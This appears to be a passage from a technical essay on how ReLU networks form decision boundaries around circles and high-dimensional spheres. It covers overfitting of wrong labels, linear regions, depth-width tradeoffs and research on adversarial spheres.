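A network can fit wrong training labels by building local exceptions. In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove results for one such case. They use data in four round clusters, with opposite clusters in the same class, and flip a fixed share of the training labels. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLUs without biases, and they train only the input weights.

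1. **After one step**, the network gives every training point its assigned label, including the wrong ones. On new points it does no better than guessing, because it acts roughly as a linear classifier on the clusters, which can't solve XOR.
2. **In later steps**, the neurons turn toward the four cluster centres. The network becomes almost perfect on new points and still reproduces every wrong label.

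In their experiments, the learning rate determined how long this took. When the rate was large compared with the initial weights, the network fitted the wrong labels at once and generalised soon afterwards. When it was smaller, both happened later. A delay between fitting the training data and generalising is called grokking.

The network can do this because the training points are almost perpendicular to each other. A gradient step adds a small multiple of each training point to the neurons' weights, and each addition changes the score at its own point much more than at any other. The network can therefore store each wrong label in its own direction. In the plane, at most two directions can be perpendicular to each other, so a classifier can't store many wrong labels this way and needs something like the small pyramids.

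The theorem's conditions are extreme. Together, they require the number of input dimensions to grow slightly faster than the fifth power of the number of training points. For 100 points, that is over ten billion dimensions, even if the unspecified constant in the conditions is only 1. The proof also covers only the first √n steps for n training points, or ten steps for 100 points.

Training doesn't always build exceptions. Xu and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Frei and colleagues, who used the same kind of data but with better separated clusters. In that work, a network stopped early in training classified new points perfectly, while its training error stayed close to the share of wrong labels. It had learned the four clusters without fitting most of the wrong labels.

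*The learning phases in NN* (2022) describes a similar order for correctly labelled data, with networks fitting most examples first and a few difficult ones later. The clearest case is a classifier without hidden layers, trained on small pictures of clothing. Its weights for each class, such as T-shirts, first came to resemble the average picture of that class, then became less recognisable as training adjusted them to reduce the loss on a few unusual pictures. The last layers of deeper networks showed the same pattern indirectly. A decoder trained to reconstruct the pictures from a layer's output became more accurate at first, then less accurate as the network's training continued.

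But a classifier without hidden layers can fit a few examples late in training without making local exceptions for them. It has a single linear map per class, so any adjustment for an unusual picture changes the scores of almost all the others. The paper's proof is also for a single-layer classifier, with two input features. It shows how fitting a few examples can shift the weights from a reliable feature to a noisier one, which changes the whole boundary.

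### Small clusters or general structure

In the post *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, Dmitry Vaintrob suggests that many weight updates matter only for a small cluster of similar inputs, as when a language model learns to complete "Barack" with "Obama", while others affect general structure, such as an understanding of logic. Vaintrob expects a spectrum between the two and calls the account a "hot take" that may be wrong.

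The argument for local updates starts from a function that is the maximum of several linear functions. Each linear function determines the output only in the region where it is the largest, so shifting it changes the output only there. If the data are smooth and the classes are close to linearly separable within each region, learning in one region resembles ordinary linear regression. Vaintrob concludes that a collection of linear regressions, at different levels of detail, should describe a network better than a single regression.

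In the three-neuron example, S(**x**) is the maximum of six linear functions, one for each edge of the hexagon. The network makes all six from three neurons, and each neuron is on in three wedges. Changing one neuron's weights therefore moves three edges, and changing the output constant moves all six. In a network with a separate set of weights for each linear function, training could move one edge by itself.

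A reply to the post proposes a more specific condition, that easily learned features have small activation regions and are active on only a few data points. In the plane, a first-layer neuron is active across a whole half-plane, so it can meet this condition only if most of the data lie on the other side of its boundary. The second-layer neuron in the eight-neuron network meets the condition exactly, because it is active only within 0.12 of **p**. Training points outside that patch have no effect on its weights.

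A public interpretability challenge shows how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of learning apart. Stephen Casper trained a small transformer to label points in the plane, with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 112, according to a secret rule. He asked others to work out the rule from the network. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn concluded that the network interpolated from nearby points instead of using a coherent algorithm, partly because its mistakes seemed to occur only near the curved parts of the boundary.

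A later analysis found that many neurons coloured a row of the plane from its left or right end up to some cutoff, and that four of the 1,024 neurons in one layer were enough to reproduce 98.7% of the network's predictions. The network made no mistakes in rows with a single class and tended to make the most in rows where the class changed twice. The analyst suggested that both accounts could be right, with the network using a general mechanism to colour rows and interpolation to decide where each colour ends.

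Evidence from this network may not carry over to circle classifiers. A transformer treats each number as a separate symbol, so it has to learn that 41 is next to 42. When a network takes coordinates as input, their numerical values already provide that order.

### More neurons, more regions

A larger network has more linear regions and could use them to make more exceptions, but it doesn't have to. Sattelberg and colleagues compared networks that solve XOR with 2, 20 and 100 hidden neurons. The smallest is the three-region network described earlier. A layer of 20 neurons can have up to 211 regions, and a layer of 100 up to 5,051. When they plotted the local linear maps of the larger networks, they saw patterns suggesting that many of the maps were redundant. XOR has only four data points, so classifying them uses at most four maps, whatever the size of the network.

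Neighbouring maps can become so similar because they differ by a single neuron's contribution, which shrinks as the layer grows. The regular polygons from the second section illustrate this.

| Neurons | Regions | Change in the gradient between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 100% of its length |
| 9 | 18 | 35% |
| 99 | 198 | 3% |

The number of regions in a network doesn't show whether they make the boundary rounder or create local exceptions. The network with 99 neurons has 33 times as many regions as the three-neuron example, but the extra regions only make the polygon rounder. In the eight-neuron network, the number of regions rises from 6 to 23, and six of the 23 make up the small hexagon around **p**.

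The number of linear regions near the data is more informative than the total number. Patel and Montufar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity as the density of linear regions over the data distribution. They show that it is lower in networks that learn low-dimensional features, and examine how training pushes networks toward lower values. Local complexity also sets an upper limit on the score's total variation, which measures how much the score changes across the data. Each steep exception adds to this variation. The small pyramid at **p**, for example, occupies 1% of the hexagon's area but adds about 9% to the total variation inside it. A low density of regions therefore limits how many steep exceptions a network can have.

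Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, try to create more regions near the data early in training. They penalize the size of the sums that go into the neurons, and phase the penalty out as training continues. Smaller sums are meant to bring kinks closer to the training points, so that more regions form there. The penalty doesn't guarantee this, because halving a neuron's weights and bias halves the sum without moving its kink line. Their theorem avoids this problem by holding the length of the weight vector fixed.

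Wei and colleagues trained networks on 500 random points in a square and counted every region. As intended, networks trained with the penalty had more regions. Their loss also fell faster, and their test accuracy was higher for most of training. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy with the penalty was higher in the early stages but similar at the end. They could not count regions in networks of that size, and one of the networks had smooth activation functions and therefore no linear regions. The faster start on ImageNet may thus have a cause other than an increase in regions.

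These results are compatible with Patel and Montufar's. Extra regions can help a network find a good boundary early in training, and further training can make many of them unnecessary.

### Boundaries around wrong labels in wide networks

Experiments on images show more directly how network size affects exceptions. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, then trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with different values of a width setting k that is normally 64. To draw the boundary, they chose three images, took the plane through them in the space of all images, and coloured each point by its predicted class. They then counted the connected regions of a single class in each plane and averaged the counts over 1,000 planes.

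| Width setting | What happened with 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|
| 4 | The network was too small to fit many of the labels; the boundaries were smooth |
| 10 | It could just fit most of the training data; the boundaries broke into many fragments, and test error peaked |
| 20 | The boundaries had fewer fragments and were smoother |
| 64 | The boundaries were smooth, and test error was lower |

At a width of 10, training from different random weights put the fragments in different places. Narrower and wider networks gave much more consistent boundaries. Even with correct labels, the number of fragments had a small peak at a width of about 7.

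The fragments appeared even around correctly labelled images, so most of them were not needed to fit the wrong labels. Mislabelled images were barely inside the region that matched their label at a width of 10, but in the middle of their own regions at 64. Somepalli and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the edge of its region in random directions and found that it increased with width from 10 onward, even for the mislabelled images. The exceptions therefore grew while test error fell. The researchers conclude that the error peak came mainly from the unnecessary fragments.

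Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, reach a similar conclusion from the loss. They altered each training image in increasingly strong steps and measured how quickly the loss changed. It changed fastest in networks just large enough to fit the data, especially around mislabeled images. Larger networks predicted the wrong label over a large volume around these images. This contradicts a common intuition from fitting curves with polynomials, that a large model fits each wrong value with a narrow spike and otherwise follows the true curve. They also found that a smoother loss did not always come with better accuracy on new images.

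The same probably could not happen in a circle classifier without reducing its accuracy on new points. Test points fill the disc evenly, so doubling the radius of an exception quadruples the number of points it misclassifies. If 20% of the labels were wrong and every training point determined the class of the area closest to it, about 20% of the disc would have the wrong class. A classifier in the plane can fit the wrong labels and still do well on new points only if it keeps its exceptions narrow. In the space of images, by contrast, a wide region can contain hardly any real photographs.

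The closest two-dimensional experiment is in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022), though it has no wrong labels. It uses four clusters at the corners of a square, and the class depends only on whether a point is on the left or the right. The test is the upper right cluster, which was left out of training.

Some networks trained on the two lower clusters, and others also trained on the upper left one. The third cluster fits the left-right rule, so a network that follows the rule should do equally well with or without it. A network that relies on similarity to its training examples should do worse when the third cluster is included, because the test points are as close to the upper left cluster as to the lower right one.

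Accuracy fell when the networks saw the third cluster, and it fell more for networks with one layer of 16 neurons than for those with one layer of two. Four layers of four neurons gave about the same result as one layer of 16. Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar reliance on examples in image classifiers, but no effect of width or depth. If larger networks made more local changes, we would expect them to depend more on nearby examples. But tilting a single straight boundary could also misclassify the upper right cluster, so the result does not show that the networks formed separate patches.

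### Changes in the score and changes in the class

Much of the disagreement between the global and local accounts arises because the studies measure different things. The table lists the most directly relevant work.

| Source | What it measures | Data |
|---|---|---|
| He and Su | Change in the score after one step | Mainly curves and walls in three dimensions; some images |
| Gamba and colleagues | Mainly how fast the loss changes around training points | Images |
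| Somepalli and colleagues | Predicted class | Planes through images |
| Xu and colleagues | Predicted class | XOR clusters in very many dimensions |
| Dasgupta and colleagues | Predicted class | Clusters in the plane; text and images |

A training step can change the score most in one place but change the class in another. Take again a training step at (0.5, 0) in the three-neuron example, and suppose it lowers the score there from 0.5 to 0.4, so the point stays inside. The same step lowers the score on the right edge by about 0.12, which moves that edge inward by roughly the same distance. Only points near the edges of the hexagon, far from the training point, change class. Local elasticity alone therefore can't show whether training makes exceptions.

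The strongest evidence for exceptions in the predicted class comes from the studies that trained networks on wrong labels. They leave little doubt that large networks can fit individual labels that go against the general pattern, but they used images or very high-dimensional clusters, where a network can fit such exceptions with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. For circles, the constructions prove only that a small network can represent an exception. None of these studies flipped labels inside a disc and then mapped the patches that networks of different widths formed around the flipped points.

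## From circles to spheres

Much of the evidence on local exceptions comes from image classifiers, whose input spaces have too many dimensions to draw. Adding dimensions to the same task is one way to see what changes in such spaces. With n inputs, the disc becomes a ball and the ring becomes a shell around it. Johnson's theorem rules out a closed boundary if no hidden layer has more than n neurons, but a single hidden layer of n + 1 neurons can form one.

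### Two ways to enclose a ball

The arrows in the three-neuron example point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. In n dimensions the triangle becomes a regular simplex, which has n + 1 corners and is a tetrahedron when n = 3. If u₁, …, uₙ₊₁ are arrows of length 1 from its centre to its corners, they again add up to zero, and the score is

score(**x**) = 1 − ReLU(u₁·**x**) − … − ReLU(uₙ₊₁·**x**)

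Every activation pattern occurs except "all on" and "all off", and each pattern that occurs gives the boundary one flat face. In n dimensions the boundary has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 faces, or 6 in the plane, 14 in three dimensions and 2,046 in ten. Sattelberg identifies the shape as the expanded simplex, formed by moving the faces of a simplex outward and filling the gaps between them.

The square solution also generalises. It becomes the hyperoctahedron |x₁| + … + |xₙ| = 1, which is an ordinary octahedron in three dimensions. One network that produces it is

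score(**x**) = n + 1 − 2 ReLU(x₁) − … − 2 ReLU(xₙ) − ReLU(n − x₁ − … − xₙ)

As in the plane, the last neuron is on throughout the shape and supplies a slope where the others are off.

The outer radius of the hyperoctahedron is √n times its inner radius. For the expanded simplex the ratio is √((n + 1)/2) if n is odd and √(n(n + 2)/(2n + 2)) if n is even.

| Dimensions | Hyperoctahedron | Expanded simplex |
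|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.34 |
| 500 | 22.4 | 15.8 |

The expanded simplex's advantage approaches a factor of √2, but both ratios grow as √n. In the hyperoctahedron, a corner such as (1, 0, …, 0) is at distance 1 from the centre and the middle of a face, (1/n, …, 1/n), is at distance 1/√n, so the ratio is √n.

In the expanded simplex, the distance to the boundary varies with direction because the number of neurons that are on varies. Toward a corner, only one neuron is on, and the score falls by about 0.7 per unit of distance. Toward the middle of one of the nearest faces, about half of the neurons are on. Each lowers the score by about 1/√n per unit, but together they lower it by about √n/2 per unit, so the boundary is much closer in that direction.

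The shell must start outside the corners, so the gap between the classes has to widen as the dimension grows. In high dimensions, small differences in radius also produce large differences in volume. In ten dimensions, the gap that the hyperoctahedron needs around a given ball has about 21 times the volume of the gap that the expanded simplex needs.

Extra neurons reduce the required gap. If a layer has 1,000 neurons with random directions and equal weights, the distance to the boundary varies by only about 5% between typical directions, whatever the dimension, though rare directions can deviate much more.

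### Training in up to eight dimensions

Sattelberg trained 100 small networks for each dimension from two to eight, once with ordinary ReLUs and once with leaky ReLUs (a leak of 0.01). Each network was trained on 10,000 points and tested on 10,000 new ones. As the dimension rose, fewer networks misclassified at most one test point, but the number that misclassified a small share of them stayed about the same.

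Sattelberg gives several reasons. The number of training points was fixed, so the points became sparser as the dimension rose. Small batches also leave the polytope slightly irregular, as they do in the plane. Most of a high-dimensional polytope's volume is near its corners, so Sattelberg expects an irregular one to overlap more with the ball and the shell.

The last reason is doubtful for the ball. A hyperoctahedron 10% too small to contain the ball cuts off 7.5% of the disc in two dimensions but at most about 2% of the ball in eight. The eight-dimensional shape has 256 faces instead of four, but each removes a far smaller share. This would help explain the pattern, because an error in the shape remains in high dimensions but reduces accuracy less.

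Random starting weights may also help, because random directions are on average closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions, as the hyperoctahedron requires. The average absolute cosine of the angle between two random directions falls from 0.64 in the plane to 0.29 in eight dimensions.

### One hidden layer or two

A second hidden layer makes a large difference if the network has to output a sharp step. In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2016) study the ball's indicator function, which is 1 inside the ball and 0 outside. They measure the error ε as the average squared difference between the network's output and the indicator. They count the final weighted sum as a layer, so their "2-layer" network has one hidden layer and their "3-layer" network has two.

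In a network with two hidden layers, groups of neurons in the first layer approximate the square of each coordinate, and the sum of these approximations is close to the squared distance from the centre. The second layer turns this sum into a steep step at the ball's surface. According to the paper's introduction, about n/ε neurons are enough, but its formal theorem gives a width of order n²/ε. Either width is manageable in high dimensions.

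With one hidden layer, the error cannot fall below a constant times 1/n⁴ unless the width is exponential in n. The proof has three steps:

1. Eldan and Shamir had already constructed a function from about n² thin shells, with the value 1 or −1 on each. One hidden layer of less than exponential width cannot bring its error below a fixed constant.
2. Each shell is the difference between two balls. If one hidden layer could approximate every ball with error ε, adding these networks together would approximate the whole function, still with one hidden layer. The root-mean-square error would be at most of order n²√ε.
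3. If ε were far below 1/n⁴, this total would be smaller than the constant in step 1, which is impossible.

The theorem applies to a distribution of points chosen to make the problem hard. Safran and Shamir also ran an experiment with 500,000 points in 100 dimensions, with distances from the center spread evenly between 0 and 2. A network with two hidden layers, of 100 and 20 neurons, had a clearly lower error than networks with a single hidden layer of 100, 200, 400 or 800 neurons, although the widest of these had about eight times as many parameters. The theorem alone can't explain a visible difference, since 1/n⁴ is one hundred-millionth when n is 100. Training, or a limitation stronger than the proven one, must also contribute.

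A single hidden layer can still classify a ball. Making its output flat on both sides of the boundary is hard, but a classifier needs only the sign of the score. For example, suppose two spheres in 500 dimensions have the same center and radii of 1 and 1.3. If 36 straight pieces approximate the square of each coordinate between −1.3 and 1.3, their sum overestimates the squared distance from the center by at most 0.66. The squared radii differ by 0.69, so one layer of about 18,000 ReLUs can separate the spheres without error.

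Smoother targets are easier to approximate. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, consider functions that depend only on the distance from the centre and change by at most 1 per unit of distance. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any of these functions on the unit ball. The width it needs grows only polynomially in n for a fixed accuracy, and only polynomially in 1/ε for a fixed dimension, where ε is now the largest error. But for some of these functions, the width can't be polynomial in both n and 1/ε. One example is max(0, 1 − |**x**|), which is the cone that the regular polygons approach, with its negative part set to zero.

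Their paper compares the difficulty to that of approximating a sphere with a polytope, which generally takes exponentially many faces. They say the analogy is indirect. A layer of n + 1 neurons already produces exponentially many faces, so the number of faces does not determine how many neurons are needed.

Safran and Lee proved in 2021 that gradient descent can learn balls with only one hidden layer, because their network also clips its output. They also show that without clipping, a network with one hidden layer needs exponential width to get below an error of order 1/n⁴ for some ball and a specific distribution. A nonlinear output can therefore replace the second hidden layer in this problem.

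Besides the frozen hidden weights and symmetric data described earlier, the proof requires a radius between 1 and 2. A fixed share of the points must lie within distance 2 of the centre, points must not be too dense near the ball's surface, and very distant points must be rare. The theorem also requires at least 12,000⁴ hidden neurons, or about 2 × 10¹⁶, though Safran and Lee did not try to reduce this number. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves that depth gives a similar advantage in training, without relying on rotational symmetry.

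### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues used the task to study adversarial examples in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*. Adversarial examples are inputs that a network misclassifies because of a small, deliberately chosen change. The data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one for each class, with radii of 1 and 1.3.

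They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 50 million different points. It classified 10 million new points from each sphere without an error. They then searched for errors by taking a random point and repeatedly moving it in the direction that raised the loss. After each step they put the point back on its own sphere, so its true class never changed.

The search found errors, and on the inner sphere the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search found no errors in classifiers trained the same way in fewer than 100 dimensions, though this doesn't prove that there were none.

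Gilmer and colleagues prove that the errors of any classifier must be close to most points unless they are extraordinarily rare. Suppose that a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. The average distance to the nearest error is then at most about

z(μ)/√n

where z(μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. The distance is greatest when all the errors form a single cap around one pole. In high dimensions, most of a sphere lies near its equator, and even a small cap extends almost that far.

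With an error rate of 1%, the limit in 500 dimensions is 0.10. On a circle, a single arc containing 1% of the points is on average 1.25 away from the other points. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises the limit in 500 dimensions only to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three kinds, including one with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters. Where they could measure the error rate, the distances were close to the limit for all three kinds of network.

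### Why a network can be almost always right with the wrong shape

To see where such errors come from, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons that square their inputs. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, its boundary is the ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

The network makes no errors if every α is between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. An α above 1 puts the ellipsoid inside the inner sphere along that axis, and an α below 1/1.3² puts it outside the outer sphere.

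With 50 million training points, every α ended up in the right range. With one million, the network again made no errors on 20 million random points, but 325 of the 500 values were wrong. From these values, Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of 10⁻²⁰. (A figure in the same paper gives 394 wrong values and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹.)

For a random point on the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is about 1/500, so the left side of the equation is close to the average of the α's. Values that are too high therefore offset values that are too low. If half of the α's are 1.2 and half are 0.5, every one is wrong, but their average is 0.85, well inside the correct range, and the classifier misclassifies fewer than one in a trillion random points on either sphere. In the plane, an ellipse with the same two values misclassifies 36% of the inner circle and 24% of the outer one.

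Even in 500 dimensions, the misclassified points in this example are close to typical points. A typical inner point has half its squared length along the axes with α = 1.2. Moving it by 0.22 raises that share to 71%, which is enough to misclassify it.

Training does little to correct such values, because the loss is an average over random points. Gilmer and colleagues started one quadratic network with every α in the correct range. The average loss fell with further training, but after 1,000 steps they could again find errors by searching. They also estimate that, with 2,000 dimensions, a classifier could leave out 62% of the coordinates and still reach an error rate of 10⁻¹⁴.

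*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 LessWrong post, cites this as evidence that gradient descent can be "dumb" in high dimensions, since a person would soon notice that every point has a length of exactly 1 or 1.3. The comparison is a little unfair, because the quadratic network found the correct solution when trained on more data.

### Later explanations

*Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) suggests that local overfitting causes the errors, based on plots of the ReLU network's boundary. But the quadratic network shows that similar errors can arise without local overfitting. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, which has no local bumps, so all its errors come from stretching or squeezing the whole boundary.

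A classifier can also solve the task using the distances between points. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. With radii of 1 and 1.3, inner points are therefore about 1.41 from each other and 1.64 from outer points, while outer points are about 1.84 from each other. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses this pattern to build a classifier with almost no errors, even on points altered by an attacker. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails on the outer sphere because an outer point's nearest neighbours are usually on the inner one.

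*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) found a more systematic failure. The network fitted its training points, but when the researchers moved each point straight outward or inward to the other sphere, it misclassified all of the moved points, even with 65,536 training examples.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced this to the output constant. They analysed infinitely wide ReLU networks in which it is the only bias. By the scaling rule for biases, moving a point outward by a factor λ multiplies the hidden neurons' contribution by λ and leaves the constant b unchanged. A score of s therefore becomes

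λs − (λ − 1)b

The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.11, so λ is 1.11. If training brings the scores to 1 on the inner sphere and −1 on the outer one, the network classifies a point moved outward correctly only if b is greater than about 10.1, and a point moved inward only if b is greater than about 9.1. As b increases, accuracy on the moved points should therefore jump from 0% to the percentage that came from the outer sphere, and then to 100%. The experiments showed these jumps. A larger initial output bias or more training data removed all the errors. Networks of ordinary width responded the same way to changes in the initial bias.

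Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from a data set in which only distance from the centre matters, not from a deeper problem with neural networks. Their remedy corrects the errors on the moved training points, but they did not show that it removes every error an attacker could find.

It is also unclear how much the spheres explain about images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that covered 1% of the images and was 6.59 away from them on average. A trained convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. Digits vary mostly along a few directions, so geometry alone does not force the errors to be this close. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that robust classifiers can exist when each class is concentrated in a small part of the space.

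Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by shrinking the same photographs to different resolutions. At higher resolutions, the classes occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space, contrary to what most of the theory assumes, but adversarial examples still became easier to construct. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

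### Slices, deletions and exceptions in many dimensions

The algebra for two inputs also holds for more. The score is still linear in each region, multiplying every bias by λ still magnifies the boundary, and deleting a first-layer neuron still changes the score on one side of a flat surface. However, it is much harder to check what a boundary looks like when there are more than two inputs.

One plot shows the whole boundary in the plane, but in 500 dimensions a random two-dimensional slice can look perfectly circular even when the boundary isn't a sphere. For the ellipsoid with values of 1.2 and 0.5, almost every random slice through the centre is close to a circle of radius 1.08, although the ellipsoid's semi-axes are 0.91 and 1.41 long. In Gilmer and colleagues' ReLU network, a random slice also showed a nearly circular boundary between the spheres, but in a slice through two of the worst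 errors, the network misclassified the entire outer circle.

Deleting a neuron also becomes harder to interpret in higher dimensions. Removing one neuron from the minimal layer always opens the boundary, because the remaining n neurons are too few to close it. In the three-neuron example, this misclassifies half of a thin ring that just touches the hexagon's corners. With eleven neurons in ten dimensions, the corresponding share is only about 2%. Someone who measured only accuracy might conclude that the neuron hardly mattered, even though the boundary was no longer closed.

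Global changes to the boundary are also harder to tell apart from local exceptions in high dimensions. In the plane, a slightly stretched circle can't produce a misclassified patch in the middle of the disc. In 500 dimensions, however, a stretched sphere can put errors close to almost every point while random tests find none. An isolated error near a correctly classified point therefore doesn't by itself show that training made a local exception there.
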